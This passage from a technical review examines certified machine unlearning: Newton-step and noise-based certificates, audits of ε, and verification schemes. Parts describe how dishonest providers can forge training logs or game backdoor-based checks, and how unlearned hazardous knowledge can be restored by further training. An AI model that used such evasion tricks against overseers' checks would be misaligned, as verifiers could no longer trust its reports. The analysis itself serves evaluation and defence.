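4. The observer doesn't know the noise b.
5. The deleted examples influenced nothing else. Many companies fit a logistic regression to features from a large network, and the certificate then covers only the regression. Guo and colleagues therefore use a network trained on public data, or one trained with differential privacy, whose own ε and δ they add to the total.

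A company can check most of these conditions before relying on the certificate. For neural networks, even the first one fails.

### Requests that depend on earlier models

Many proofs also assume that people decide whether to request deletion of their data without looking at the model, but they may do so because of what it reveals. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) gives the example of security researchers who demonstrate an attack on a public model that targets a minority group, which leads members of that group to request deletion.

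Such requests can break a guarantee. Suppose a company tosses a coin for each person to decide which of two models to train on their record, then publishes both models. When someone leaves, the company retrains only the model that used their record. If people decide to leave without looking at the models, the original coin tosses still divide everyone else at random, as full retraining would. But models tend to be more confident about their own training examples, so people may work out which model used their record. If everyone whose record trained the first model leaves and ten people remain, all ten records are in the second model. Full retraining would toss the coins again and produce that split with a probability of only 1 in 1,024.

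SISA, an unlearning framework, relies on a similar random division. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) tested two versions of it that match retraining perfectly when deletion requests don't depend on the published models. On three image datasets, they found sequences of requests that made the result clearly different from retraining.

Their remedy is to apply differential privacy to the random choices made in training rather than to the data. If the published outputs reveal almost nothing about those choices, deletion requests based on the outputs can't depend much on those choices either. A guarantee for fixed requests then extends to adaptive ones, with slightly larger ε and δ. This increase grows with the number of random choices, so a complicated training process needs stronger privacy.

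The logistic regression algorithm that Guo and colleagues published draws its noise once, at training, and keeps it through later deletions. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless list the method among those already safe against adaptive deletion requests, because they say it adds noise after the request. In an adaptive request, someone might ask for deletion only if a particular published weight is unusually high. The noise that raised the weight would then stay in the model, whereas retraining would draw new noise. A company that expects adaptive requests shouldn't assume that the original proof covers them.

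Definitions without adaptive requests were still popular in 2026, according to *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026). Cianfarani and Cohen also describe how other people's deletions can expose someone who leaves their data in. In their example, Bob checks a model before its release, finds that it doesn't repeat his personal information and leaves his data in. The company then processes everyone else's deletions together and publishes the weights of the new model, which does repeat his information. An unlearning certificate doesn't protect Bob because it covers only the forget set, and his data isn't in it. Cianfarani and Cohen also cite an experiment on membership inference, which tests whether an example was in the training data. Deleting the records most exposed to membership inference left other records more exposed than before.

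### A Newton step for neural networks

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, adapt the Newton step to losses that aren't convex. They make two changes. Training keeps the list of parameters within a distance C of zero, and the Newton step adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so that the matrix it has to invert behaves like that of a convex loss. They prove that the edited model then differs from the retrained one by at most

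2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λmin)

M is an upper bound on how quickly the loss's curvature changes, and λmin is the smallest curvature in any direction at the trained model. λmin is negative if the loss curves downwards in at least one direction there.

This bound is smaller than 2C only if MC + λ is smaller than λ + λmin, that is, if λmin exceeds MC. In a neural network, the loss is usually flat or curves downwards in some directions, so λmin is around zero or below and the bound is at least 2C. But any two models in the region allowed for the parameters are already within 2C of each other, because the region is 2C wide. A company could therefore skip the Newton step, add enough noise to the original model to cover a distance of 2C, and get the same guarantee with no more noise.

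Zhang and colleagues recommend a larger λ because it lowers the bound. But as λ grows, the bound only falls towards 2C, and the Newton step shrinks towards zero. On CIFAR-10, with C = 20, raising λ from 10 to 10,000 cut the calculated bound from 390 to 43.8, but the measured distance to a retrained network stayed at 26.2.

Their main experiments removed 1,000 random images from each of three networks. They set M to 1 and λmin to 0 by hand, since they considered true values too hard to compute. The table puts their settings into the bound and into the noise rule:

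| | Digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | House numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius C | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| λ | 1 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Bound on the distance | 220 | 44 | 40.4 |
| Width of the region, 2C | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| σ needed for ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ | 1,066 | 213 | 196 |
| σ used | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Zhang and colleagues first chose a noise level that would keep the networks accurate, then worked out which certificate it supported. The noise was more than 100,000 times too small for a certificate at ε = 1. They report ε between 100 and 5,000, with δ between 0.1 and 1. At ε = 100, the definition allows an outcome to be e¹⁰⁰ times (a 44-digit number) as likely under one model as under the other, and at δ = 1 any two models satisfy it. Even these figures look optimistic, because the listed settings and the noise rule give an ε of about 49,000 for the digits network at δ = 0.1,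 and the rule understates ε when it is far above 1.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that guessed constants make the certified level imprecise, but maintain that the certification still holds. This is true in the narrow sense that any two noisy models satisfy the definition for some ε and δ, but a user can't learn anything from a certificate without reliable values for both.

Other conditions are doubtful too. The theorem requires λ to exceed the largest curvature. For the digits network, the paper estimates that curvature at about 12 but uses λ = 1. It argues that a smaller λ gives a larger but still valid bound. That requires λ + λmin to be positive, and λmin was not measured. The proof also assumes that the slope at the retrained minimum is zero, which can be false if the minimum lies on the edge of the permitted region.

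Inverting the curvature matrix exactly is too slow for most networks, so the experiments used a faster approximation, which has its own bound. Zhang and colleagues later corrected an error in that bound, which added a term. For a million parameters, C = 20 and a 1% chance of failure, the added term is about 2,700 even with the other constants at their most favourable, so the value of 43.8 can't have come from the corrected formula.

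On CIFAR-10, the original network classified 88.0% of the deleted images correctly, the network retrained without them 82.7%, and the "certified" network 87.8%. The edit hardly changed accuracy on the images whose influence it was supposed to remove.

### Constants estimated from samples

A possible improvement is to measure the constants instead of choosing them. Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, do this for continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks and may later have to forget some of them. They kept an image network fixed and trained only a three-layer, 419,684-parameter addition to it on 30 tasks from CIFAR-100.

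Their proofs require the steepest slope L of the loss, and its largest and smallest curvature, throughout a ball around the starting parameters. They sampled 100 random points in a ball of radius 25 and cautiously rounded the most extreme values they found, which gave L = 1.17 and curvature between −0.8 and 5. With these constants, the calculated error limit for the better of their methods was about 0.022, and the measured errors were about 0.004. Adding noise calibrated for ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁶ left accuracy close to that of retraining.

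But the proof needs a value that the loss never exceeds, and the largest of 100 samples may be below the true maximum. If 1% of the ball had higher curvature, 100 samples drawn uniformly from the ball would miss that region 37% of the time. If the region were one millionth of the ball, they would almost always miss it.

Random sampling has a worse problem with this many parameters. In 419,684 dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance, including the direction in which training moves. If training ends at a distance s from the start, practically every sampled point is at least about s away from the trained model. The samples therefore provide little information about the regions where the theorem uses the constants.

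The estimate of L is the weakest. Hu and colleagues divided the difference in loss between two sampled points by the distance between them, which measures only the slope along the line joining the points. For a function with the same slope everywhere, the result for a random pair would typically be about 1/650 of the true slope. They also measured the average loss over a dataset, but their condition applies to the loss on each example, which can be much steeper.

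The error limit is proportional to L, so if the true L were ten times larger, the certificate would need ten times as much noise. The measured errors stayed within the calculated limits, which is encouraging for those runs. But a certificate should also cover deletions that nobody tested, and for those it depends on unproven constants. Even with correct constants, a certificate at ε = 8 would allow an observer to guess right 99.97% of the time.

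The basic version of the method adds noise only to the published model. The company keeps a copy without noise for further training, and that copy may still contain information from the deleted tasks. Hu and colleagues offer a stronger version that also protects the internal copy.

### Clipping and noise

Koloskova and colleagues avoid the unknown constants altogether. Their method first shrinks the trained model, if necessary, so that its parameters lie within a distance C₀ of zero. It then takes T steps of further training on the retain set. Each step shrinks any gradient longer than C₁ to that length, multiplies it by the learning rate γ, and adds fresh Gaussian noise to the parameters. The noise needed in each step is

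σ² = [9 ln(1/δ) / (ε²T)] · (C₀ + C₁γT)²

The formula follows from comparing two runs, one that starts from the original model and one that starts from a retrained model. After clipping, they start at most 2C₀ apart. Each step adds at most 2γC₁ to that distance, so after T steps it is at most 2(C₀ + γC₁T). The noise added over the T steps has a total variance of Tσ², and the formula makes this noise large enough to hide the distance. The argument doesn't assume that the loss is convex or smooth, or that training reached a minimum.

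Adding the noise gradually takes at least as much noise in total as clipping the model and adding it all at once, but training between additions can repair some of the damage. The company can also pull the parameters towards zero at every step. This shrinks the initial difference between the runs, so less noise is needed, but it also weakens what the model had learned.

The proof assumes only one thing about the starting model, that it lies within C₀ of zero, so it would work equally well if the second run started from an untrained network. A certificate with a small ε therefore hides what the original model learned from the retained examples as thoroughly as what it learned from the deleted ones. The network has to relearn most of what it got from the retained examples.

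The experiments are consistent with this. One run on CIFAR-10 used a network with 20,000 parameters and unlearned a random tenth of the data. Accuracy fell almost to zero during the noisy steps, then overtook retraining after about one epoch (a full pass through the data) of ordinary training. It reached 50% after 23 epochs, compared with 30 for retraining and 25 for clipping and adding noise once. The savings were smaller with a larger network that was pretrained on public images and had only a small addition to unlearn. Reaching 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 took 32 epochs instead of 34.

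Koloskova and colleagues state that all these runs achieved ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, but their listed settings don't support this. One setting for CIFAR-10 takes a single noisy step with C₀ = 0.1, C₁ = 10, γ = 0.01 and a slight pull towards zero. Two runs can then end up 0.398 apart. The formula above requires noise of about 2.0 for that distance, and the tightest known formula for Gaussian noise requires about 1.5. The listed noise is only 0.281, which gives ε ≈ 6.6 at the stated δ. The other settings listed for this method have the same ratio of distance to noise. This doesn't affect the theorem, but the accuracy figures come from runs with about a fifth of the noise that the stated guarantee needs. The single-dose baseline used the full amount, so the comparison between the two is uneven.

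In the same setting, little of the original model can survive. After clipping, its parameter vector has a length of at most 0.1, while noise of 0.281 in each of 20,000 parameters has a length of about 40. Any advantage over retraining may come more from the random starting point or the training schedule than from what is left of the original model.

The guarantee holds only if the company keeps the intermediate models secret, because the proof covers only the last one. The noisy steps must also use plain stochastic gradient descent, which, unlike many popular optimisers, keeps no memory of earlier steps. The definition covers successive deletions only if requests don't depend on earlier models. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that the method gets harder to use as the number of parameters grows.

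They compare their conditions with those of other certificates for neural networks:

- Langevin methods add noise throughout the original training, so a company can't apply them to a model it has already trained in the ordinary way. The loss must be smooth, meaning that its slope can't change abruptly, and the company must know a limit on how fast the slope changes. One version also requires the loss to be bounded, and another puts a condition on the distribution of models that training approaches.
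- Rewind-to-Delete returns to an earlier saved version of the model and continues training without the forget set. It also requires a smooth loss and noise added to the trained model, and the amount of noise grows exponentially with the smoothness limit.
- Differentially private training limits the influence of every example from the start, so deletion needs no further work. It doesn't require a smooth or convex loss, but the protection weakens as more people leave. If the guarantee for one person is ε, the guarantee for k people is kε. On CIFAR-100, a model trained this way never exceeded 20% accuracy within 50 epochs, although its target was a much weaker ε = 50 for a forget set of only 0.5% of the data.

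Many neural networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its slope jumps at zero, so the loss of these networks isn't smooth. Even for smooth networks, the limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change is usually too hard to compute.

None of these experiments certified deletion from a large language model. In October 2026, Cianfarani and Cohen called unlearning methods in general "not yet suitable for large-scale deployments". For now, the easiest way for a company with a large network to get a meaningful certificate is to train the network without personal data and use that data only to train a small convex model on top.

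### Removing examples and removing knowledge

All these certificates cover the removal of training examples. Koloskova and colleagues distinguish this from concept unlearning, which tries to remove a topic, such as the Harry Potter books or some kind of harmful content, from a language model. Concept unlearning methods usually change the model's representations or train it to imitate another model, and they rarely come with a proof.

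Suppose 40 web pages explain how to make a toxin, and the forget set contains 39 of them. Full retraining without those 39 pages satisfies the definition with ε = δ = 0, but the new model may have learned the recipe from the fortieth. It might also infer the recipe from chemistry textbooks even if all 40 pages were removed. The certificate would be correct in both cases, because it compares the model with one trained on the remaining data.

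The same applies to personal information. If someone asks a company to delete their posts, but their friends' posts mention their address, a model perfectly retrained without the deleted posts can still repeat the address.

Removing a model's knowledge of a subject doesn't remove the influence of the examples it was trained on. If a model refuses to discuss a book, or no longer produces its text, its parameters may still reveal whether the book was in the training data. Similarly, LEACE's theorem doesn't cover the influence of any person's biography on the model's parameters.

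A developer who wants to use certified unlearning against dangerous knowledge would first have to find every training example that contributes to it, including ones that never mention the topic. The certificate takes this list of examples, called the forget set, as given, so it doesn't show whether the list is complete.

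## Can an unlearning claim be tested?

If an unlearning method meets its stated ε, then ε limits how reliably anyone can distinguish its output from a model that never saw the deleted data. An auditor can therefore test the claim by trying to distinguish the two, and a single observer who exceeds that limit refutes it.

### From guesses to a bound on ε

When δ = 0 and the two models are equally likely, the observer guesses right with a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Rearranged, an accuracy of A implies

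ε ≥ ln( A / (1 − A) )

Suppose an auditor guesses right 90 times out of 100. If the auditor's true accuracy is 90%, then ε is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. But the auditor may have been lucky. At 95% confidence, we can only say that the true accuracy is above about 83.6%, which gives ε ≥ 1.6. This result refutes a company's claim that ε = 1, but not a claim that ε = 2.

Auditors can miss a serious leak if they look only at an attack's overall accuracy. Suppose an attack answers "deleted" in 10% of the cases where the model had trained on the record, and in 0.1% of the cases where it hadn't. Its accuracy is just under 55%, which implies only that ε is at least 0.2. But the definition also limits the ratio between those two rates to e^ε, so ε must be at least ln(10/0.1), or 4.6. Auditors therefore usually work with the two error rates separately.

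Collecting one guess from each trained model is slow. After n guesses, all correct, the lower bound on ε is only about ln(n/3), so showing that ε is above 50 would take more than 10²² training runs.

### The July 2026 audit

Sarmasarkar and colleagues avoid this problem by collecting many guesses from each run:

1. They divide a pool of candidate examples into m batches and choose half of the batches at random.
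2. They train a model on the retain set plus the chosen half, then use the unlearning method to remove that half.
3. The auditor queries the finished model, labels some batches "deleted" and equally many "never used", and abstains on the rest.
4. They count the correct labels and repeat the process with a new random half.

The auditor knows the algorithms, the starting parameters and the order of the training examples, but not which half was chosen or what noise the method added. Before the test, the auditor runs the whole procedure many times to learn how the model's confidence in each example differs between the two cases.

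To turn the score into a bound, they use the fact that every unlearned model should be within ε of the same retrained model, so any two unlearned models should be within 2ε of each other. With six batches, for example, there are 20 ways to choose three. An auditor can then name the right three with a probability of at most

e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19)

which is 5% for ε = 0 and 28% for ε = 1. If the auditor's average score would occur less than 5% of the time under a given ε, the test rejects that ε. The lower bound is the largest value it rejects.

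They audited four heuristic methods on two tasks. The first used a small image network, about 55% accurate on CIFAR-100, and a pool of 4,500 images drawn either at random or from classes almost absent from the retain set. The second used a network of 825,220 parameters that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays, and a pool of dialogue from 33 of 300 roles. Each audit used 50 preparatory runs and 10 test runs, with 3,000 guesses per run for the images and 100 for the text. The table gives the lower bounds on ε.

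| Method | CIFAR-100, random pool | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton step plus noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Training to raise the loss on the forget set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Alternating between the last two | 96–101 | 0–66 | 0.17–14.4 |

Bounds above 50 were common for images but never occurred for text. A bound of 80, worked backwards through the formula, corresponds to about 66% correct answers among the 3,000 guesses, so it doesn't mean that the auditor was nearly certain about any image. The bound is high because weak evidence about thousands of images adds up, and an unlearning certificate has to cover all the deleted images together. The evidence about any one person whose photograph was in the pool is much weaker, with odds of roughly two to one.

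Three of the four methods add no noise, so almost nothing about the result is random to an auditor who knows the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The true ε must therefore be very large whenever the deleted data changed the model. The audit also shows that a practical attack can detect the change.

The Newton step comes from Zhang and colleagues' work on certified unlearning for neural networks. Sarmasarkar and colleagues attribute its failure to a lack of convexity. But Zhang and colleagues' theorem was written for non-convex losses, and too little noise is a likelier explanation. The audit used noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001. Raising the standard deviation to 0.01 cut the audited bound from 142.5 to 0.2, but the network's test accuracy fell from 51% to 19%.

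### How different are the certified methods?

Certified methods did far better. For the clipping method of Koloskova and colleagues, the lower bound was about zero at every setting, even one whose certificate guaranteed only ε = 100,000. Rewind-to-Delete also had small bounds, but its certificate requires every training step to use the full dataset. This left the original network only about 4% accurate, so it had learned little that could leak.

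The contrast with the heuristic methods comes partly from the settings. For certified methods, the auditor used six batches of 750 images, because the noise makes smaller batches too hard to tell apart. This took 50 preparatory runs for each of the 20 possible choices, plus 100 test runs. By the paper's formula, even guessing correctly in all 100 test runs would have given a bound of only about 3.2. The settings for the heuristic methods on CIFAR-100 allowed bounds of more than 1,000.

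Batch size matters for heuristic methods too. For training to raise the loss on the forget set, the bound was as high as 90 when the auditor judged single images, but at most 1.3 with nine batches of 500. An auditor who used only large batches might have thought the method fairly safe.

The clipping method still does better in one comparison on nearly equal terms. With 45 batches of 100 images and 40 guesses per run, the bound was 13.3 for the method that raises the loss on the forget set. It was 0.007 for a version of clipping with far less noise than its certificate requires, measured just after the first unlearning step. So the noise seems to hide the deleted data from this kind of attack.

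### What a low bound leaves open

An audited bound above the certified ε refutes the claim, but a lower one may only mean that the attack was weak. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used simple problems with convex losses to test how much an audit can miss. For a method that clips a linear regression model and adds noise, the certified ε was 10 but the audited bound was 2.5. For a Newton method on a problem with one parameter, the certified ε was 50 but the audited bound was only 1.5. Each gap may come partly from a proof that requires more noise than necessary and partly from the auditor missing something, and the audit alone can't separate the two.

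Many simpler audits train an attack to distinguish training examples from examples the model never saw, then count a deleted example as forgotten if the attack places it in the second group. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, object that deleted examples can differ from both groups. For instance, a method that raises the loss on the forget set may leave the model unusually bad at exactly those examples, which is a clue that they were deleted. Their theorem gives an upper limit on the error, and this limit grows with the mismatch, so the theorem shows that such audits can go wrong but not how often they do. The July 2026 audit largely avoids the problem because its auditor learns from models that have already undergone unlearning.

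The July 2026 test also assumes δ = 0, but methods that add Gaussian noise can only provide guarantees with a small positive δ, so a high bound doesn't strictly refute their certificates. Extending the test is difficult because its error term multiplies δ by the number of possible answers. With 4,500 batches and 3,000 guesses, that number has more than 1,900 digits, so even δ = 10⁻¹⁰ makes the test useless. An auditor can allow for δ by collecting one guess per run, but can then establish only small bounds.

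The computing time required also limits testing. One cycle of training and unlearning took 45 minutes to an hour on a single graphics card, and all the experiments took about two weeks. Few outsiders could retrain a large language model even once. Outsiders would also need the provider's data and code, and would have to trust that the provider uses the same code on real deletion requests.

### Providers who cheat

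People who can't rerun training might test the provider's model by planting a marker in their data. Before handing over their photographs, they add a small pattern that trains the model to produce an unusual response. After asking for deletion, they give the model an image containing the pattern and check whether it still produces that response.

A dishonest provider can pass this check without deleting anything. According to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, *Verification of Machine Unlearning Is Fragile* (2024) showed that such schemes can be gamed, and *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism. As Sun and colleagues point out, ordinary defences against planted patterns also suppress the response this check looks for. The rest of what the model learned from the photographs stays. Any check based only on a model's answers has the same problem, because the provider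 controls those answers. The attack in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) changes the answers but not the internal representations, and it deceived such checks about 97% of the time.

Inspecting a model's parameters doesn't settle whether a company retrained it after a deletion request. A model that stores only the average of its training data would store 5 after training on 4, 5 and 6. If the person who supplied the 5 asks for deletion, retraining on 4 and 6 also gives 5, so nobody can tell from the stored number whether the company retrained the model or did nothing.

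Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that a provider can create such coincidences on purpose. Suppose the provider must hand over a training log that lists the parameters before and after each step and the batch of examples used. A verifier repeats the steps and accepts the log if the results match within a small tolerance. The provider can fake a deletion with a method called forging. It keeps the old model and, for every step that used the deleted example, searches for a batch without that example that produces nearly the same update. It lists the new batch in the log instead, so the log describes training that never happened.

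Forging is possible because each update averages the contributions of many examples. With b random examples in a batch, the variance of that average is proportional to 1/b, so updates from large batches are all similar. Thudi and colleagues prove that, as batches grow, the probability of a successful forgery approaches 1 for any tolerance above zero. In tests on a small network for handwritten digits, their forged updates differed from the real ones by about 10⁻⁶ with batches of 1,000 images.

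They conclude that neither a model nor its training log can prove unlearning, and that only the process can be audited. They also say that forging invalidates all existing approximate methods, but this is too strong for certified ones. The (ε, δ) definition compares how likely each model is under honest training, where batches are random, whereas a forger chooses the batches deliberately. A customer still needs evidence that the provider ran the certified method, and can't get it from the parameters.

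### How easy is forging?

The tolerance must be above zero because rounding makes honest repetitions of the same computation differ slightly. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these differences on four networks with up to 5.7 million parameters and compared them with the errors of existing forging attacks. When an attack replaced a whole batch, its error was at least 10,000 times the largest difference between honest repetitions in 32-bit arithmetic, so a verifier who set the tolerance just above the rounding noise would detect the attack.

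The margin shrinks when a provider needs to replace only one example in a large batch. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, the error from replacing one example in 100 was sometimes no larger than rounding noise. However, the attack's success varied a lot during training, and a provider forging the log has to replace the example every time it appears.

Choosing a tolerance is harder if the verifier uses different hardware. For the digit network, repeating a step on the same kind of chip changed the result by about 10⁻⁸, while switching to another kind changed it by up to 10⁻⁶. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, a verifier could therefore reject an honest provider. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is about as large as the smallest forging errors that Thudi and colleagues reported, though they used larger batches. If the verifier has the original chip and software and fixes the order of operations,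 repeating an honest step gives exactly the same result, so the tolerance can be zero.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how common forgeries are among all possible data points. For linear regression, the update from an example with inputs x and target y is proportional to (x·w − y)x, where w is the list of weights. A replacement that produces exactly the same update must have inputs that are a multiple of x, and a target to match. If the model also has an intercept, only the original example works. For approximate forgeries with tolerance τ, inputs with d entries, and a search region of radius R, the share of the region that contains forgeries is at most

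d/(d − 1) · τ/R²

With d = 10, R = 1 and τ = 10⁻⁶, that is about one point in a million. For small enough τ, the share is proportional to τ^d, which is far smaller. They prove related results for neural networks under extra conditions on the loss.

Forgers don't pick points at random, so forging may be less limited than Dixit and colleagues conclude. Their paper acknowledges that in linear regression, a provider can find a replacement by solving an equation. As a defence, it suggests looking for batches that differ statistically from ordinary data, which would work best against invented examples. Such a test is less likely to catch a provider who uses only genuine photographs from the retain set, but that provider has fewer choices and usually gets a worse match.

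Both sets of results are compatible with Thudi and colleagues' theorem, because they proved that forgeries exist when batches are large enough, not that they are easy to find in practice. On present evidence, a careful verifier with the original hardware can catch the known attacks on small networks, but nobody has shown that better attacks are impossible. Suliman and colleagues only conjecture that finding valid exact forgeries may be computationally infeasible, even for logistic regression. The log's starting model must also be trustworthy, because if it has already learned the deleted data, every recorded step can be genuine and the data's influence will remain.

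### Evidence about the process

A provider can instead offer evidence that a particular program ran. One option is trusted hardware, a protected area of a chip that the rest of the computer can't read or alter. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) describes how such a chip issues a signed report that the expected unlearning code was loaded into a genuine protected area. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes a system that uses Intel's version to track which parts of a model each record affected and to retrain those parts after a deletion. The customer has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's security. The signed report also doesn't show whether copies of the old model exist elsewhere.

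A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider convince a verifier that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data or parameters, and it doesn't require a trusted chip. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a system with three such proofs, which cover the original training, the unlearning, and the absence of the deleted record from the remaining dataset. An almost identical copy could remain in that dataset, because it would count as a different record.

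Proofs of retraining are still vulnerable to forging if the provider chooses the batches, because it can compute each step correctly on examples picked to imitate the deleted ones. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defences against two known forging strategies. If a public random number determined every batch, the provider couldn't choose the examples itself.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce a proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces it by proving only updates to a small set of added parameters. In its smaller setting, proving each training step took about 17 seconds and 24 gigabytes of memory, so 10,000 steps would take almost two days. But a laptop verified the final proof for a whole run in 0.18 seconds.

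*zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends the measurements to language models with up to 13 billion parameters, the largest in these studies. But the researchers timed individual operations on artificial data, one 512-token sequence at a time, and added up the times rather than proving a complete training run at that size. Training normally takes a very large number of steps, each with many sequences, so proving that a leading model was retrained is not yet feasible.

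Maheri and colleagues avoid retraining. In their setting, a company has distributed a model to phones, and each phone has adapted it to its owner's private data. The company now wants proof that every phone has removed certain examples. It sends a list of weights to set to zero, chosen because they matter most for those examples. Each phone applies the list, adjusts other weights to recover lost accuracy, and proves that it followed the procedure. For an image model, generating the proof took about two hours and less than 0.7 gigabytes of memory, and the proof was about 400 megabytes. They estimate that this is more than ten million times faster than verification by retraining.

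The proof shows that the phone ran the agreed edit, but not that the edit removed the examples' influence. Setting important weights to zero is a heuristic, and the July 2026 audit gives reason to doubt untested heuristics. For a guarantee about influence, the provider would have to prove that it ran a certified method whose conditions hold. That proof would also have to cover the random noise, because a provider who can redraw the noise until the result suits it no longer meets the theorem's assumptions.

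Rounding can break this chain too, because the certificate assumes exact arithmetic, but the provider releases a file of rounded numbers. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) introduces ExecCert, a check that compares the actual file with a declared standard before release. ExecCert changed some decisions about whether a model was fit to release when applied to four published unlearning programs. Each proof update takes a number of operations proportional to the square of the model's dimension, about a trillion for a dimension of one million, so this approach suits small models best.

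## Where have guarantees been stated beyond their conditions?

A critic can show that someone has overstated a guarantee only by comparing the broader claim with the theorem behind it. If a company advertises an unlearning method that has no proof, the advertisement may be false, but it doesn't overstate a theorem. Researchers usually publish their theorems alongside their claims, while companies often publish neither, so the cases that anyone can check come mostly from research papers. That doesn't mean researchers overstate their results more than companies do.

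### Overstated theorems

Authors sometimes claim more than their proofs support. The table below lists two examples from earlier sections: the assumption about linear classifiers in *Null It Out* and the ε = 1 that Koloskova and colleagues reported.

Guarantees are also sometimes overstated when a theorem is summarised. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on making models forget data or preventing them from learning it. It describes certified unlearning as a guarantee that the unlearned model is "statistically indistinguishable" from one that never trained on the deleted data. The paper's formal definition allows a difference that depends on ε and δ, so the description is accurate only if both are close to zero.

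The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, commissioned an expert report on deleting personal data from AI systems. The report, Shrishak's *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision* (2025), lists SISA as a method of exact unlearning. It omits the condition that deletion requests must not depend on the published models, although Gupta and colleagues had already shown that when requests do depend on them, the result may not match full retraining.

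| Claim | Made by | What the theorem supports | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear classifier can't pass on an erased attribute | *Null It Out* and others | Every linear score has the same average in each group | The property is narrower |
| Certified models are indistinguishable from retrained ones | Zhang, Xia and colleagues | The difference has a limit that depends on ε and δ | The property is narrower |
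| A Newton step certifies unlearning in a neural network | Zhang, Dong and colleagues | A certificate, if the constants chosen by hand are true limits | Some conditions are doubtful and others unchecked |
| SISA unlearns exactly | Shrishak | An exact match, if requests don't depend on published models | A condition is unchecked |
| Unlearning runs achieved ε = 1 | Koloskova and colleagues | ε of about 6.6 at the listed noise level | The program differs from the calculation |

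Two other disputes don't belong in the table. The jailbreak theorem of Cheng and colleagues is false as printed, so it isn't a true theorem stated beyond its conditions. The dispute over the verifier ERAN is about what soundness means.

Summaries can also understate a theorem. Shrishak writes that approximate unlearning "lacks strong guarantees". That is a fair description of most of the methods he lists, such as further training or deliberate mislabelling, which are heuristics. But certified unlearning is also approximate, and its guarantee can be strong for a small convex model. A regulator who took the sentence literally might reject a well-founded certificate for a logistic regression.

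Many researchers are careful about how they state their guarantees. Belrose and colleagues claim only linear erasure, and Robey and colleagues call the condition behind SmoothLLM a simplifying assumption. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses "structural removal" instead of the standard term "exact unlearning", because readers could take the standard term to mean that such methods can perfectly unlearn anything. It also warns that real implementations don't always satisfy a theorem's assumptions, in which case the method may still work reasonably well but no longer has a guarantee.

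### Claims of removal without a theorem

Some of the boldest claims about erasure are about methods that have no proof. Shrishak writes that one way of retraining image generators "eliminates visual concepts", including artistic styles and nudity. Liu and Zhang found that concepts erased by retraining often come back, so "suppresses" would have been a safer word.

Bogen and colleagues criticise the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, prepared by experts for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The report says that machine unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", such as those that would help someone make biological weapons. This is a weak example of an overstated guarantee, because the wording is cautious and the quoted passage doesn't appeal to a theorem. The criticism is still useful, because a model can work out dangerous formulas from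 ordinary school chemistry, and removing all that chemistry would make the model much less useful. Bogen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers restored knowledge of biological hazards that a model had unlearned by training it on harmless, unrelated text.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues call this kind of forgetting "shallow" and argue that it leads to false claims of removal. In one test, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 after altering one class of photographs so that models would learn little from them. They then used several methods to unlearn that class, and searched for small parameter changes, with an L2 norm of 0.4, that would restore the network's ability to recognise unaltered photographs of it. After these attacks, every method except fine-tuning gave results clearly different from those of a retrained network.

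A valid unlearning certificate would limit such a difference. The (ε, δ) definition holds for every set of models, including the set of all models on which a particular recovery attack succeeds. Therefore

P(attack succeeds on the unlearned model) ≤ e^ε · P(attack succeeds on a retrained model) + δ

If an attack works on 10% of retrained models, then with ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ it works on at most about 11% of unlearned ones. This holds even if the attacker alters the parameters or trains the model further, as long as they don't also have a copy of the original model. But if a retrained model can easily learn the deleted material again, so can the unlearned one, and the certificate doesn't prevent this.

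### Official guidance on robustness

NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, describes randomized smoothing fairly precisely. It limits the claim of provable robustness to attacks measured in the L2 norm and notes that smoothing typically certifies only some test inputs. It also warns that formal verification takes a lot of computation, is hard to apply to large networks, and supports only certain mathematical operations.

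NIST groups smoothing and formal verification with adversarial training as the three main kinds of defence that "have proven to be resilient", which a hurried reader could take to mean that all three come with proofs. Adversarial training has survived many attacks, but it has no proof. NIST's description of smoothing also doesn't mention that each certificate has a small chance of being wrong because of sampling error.

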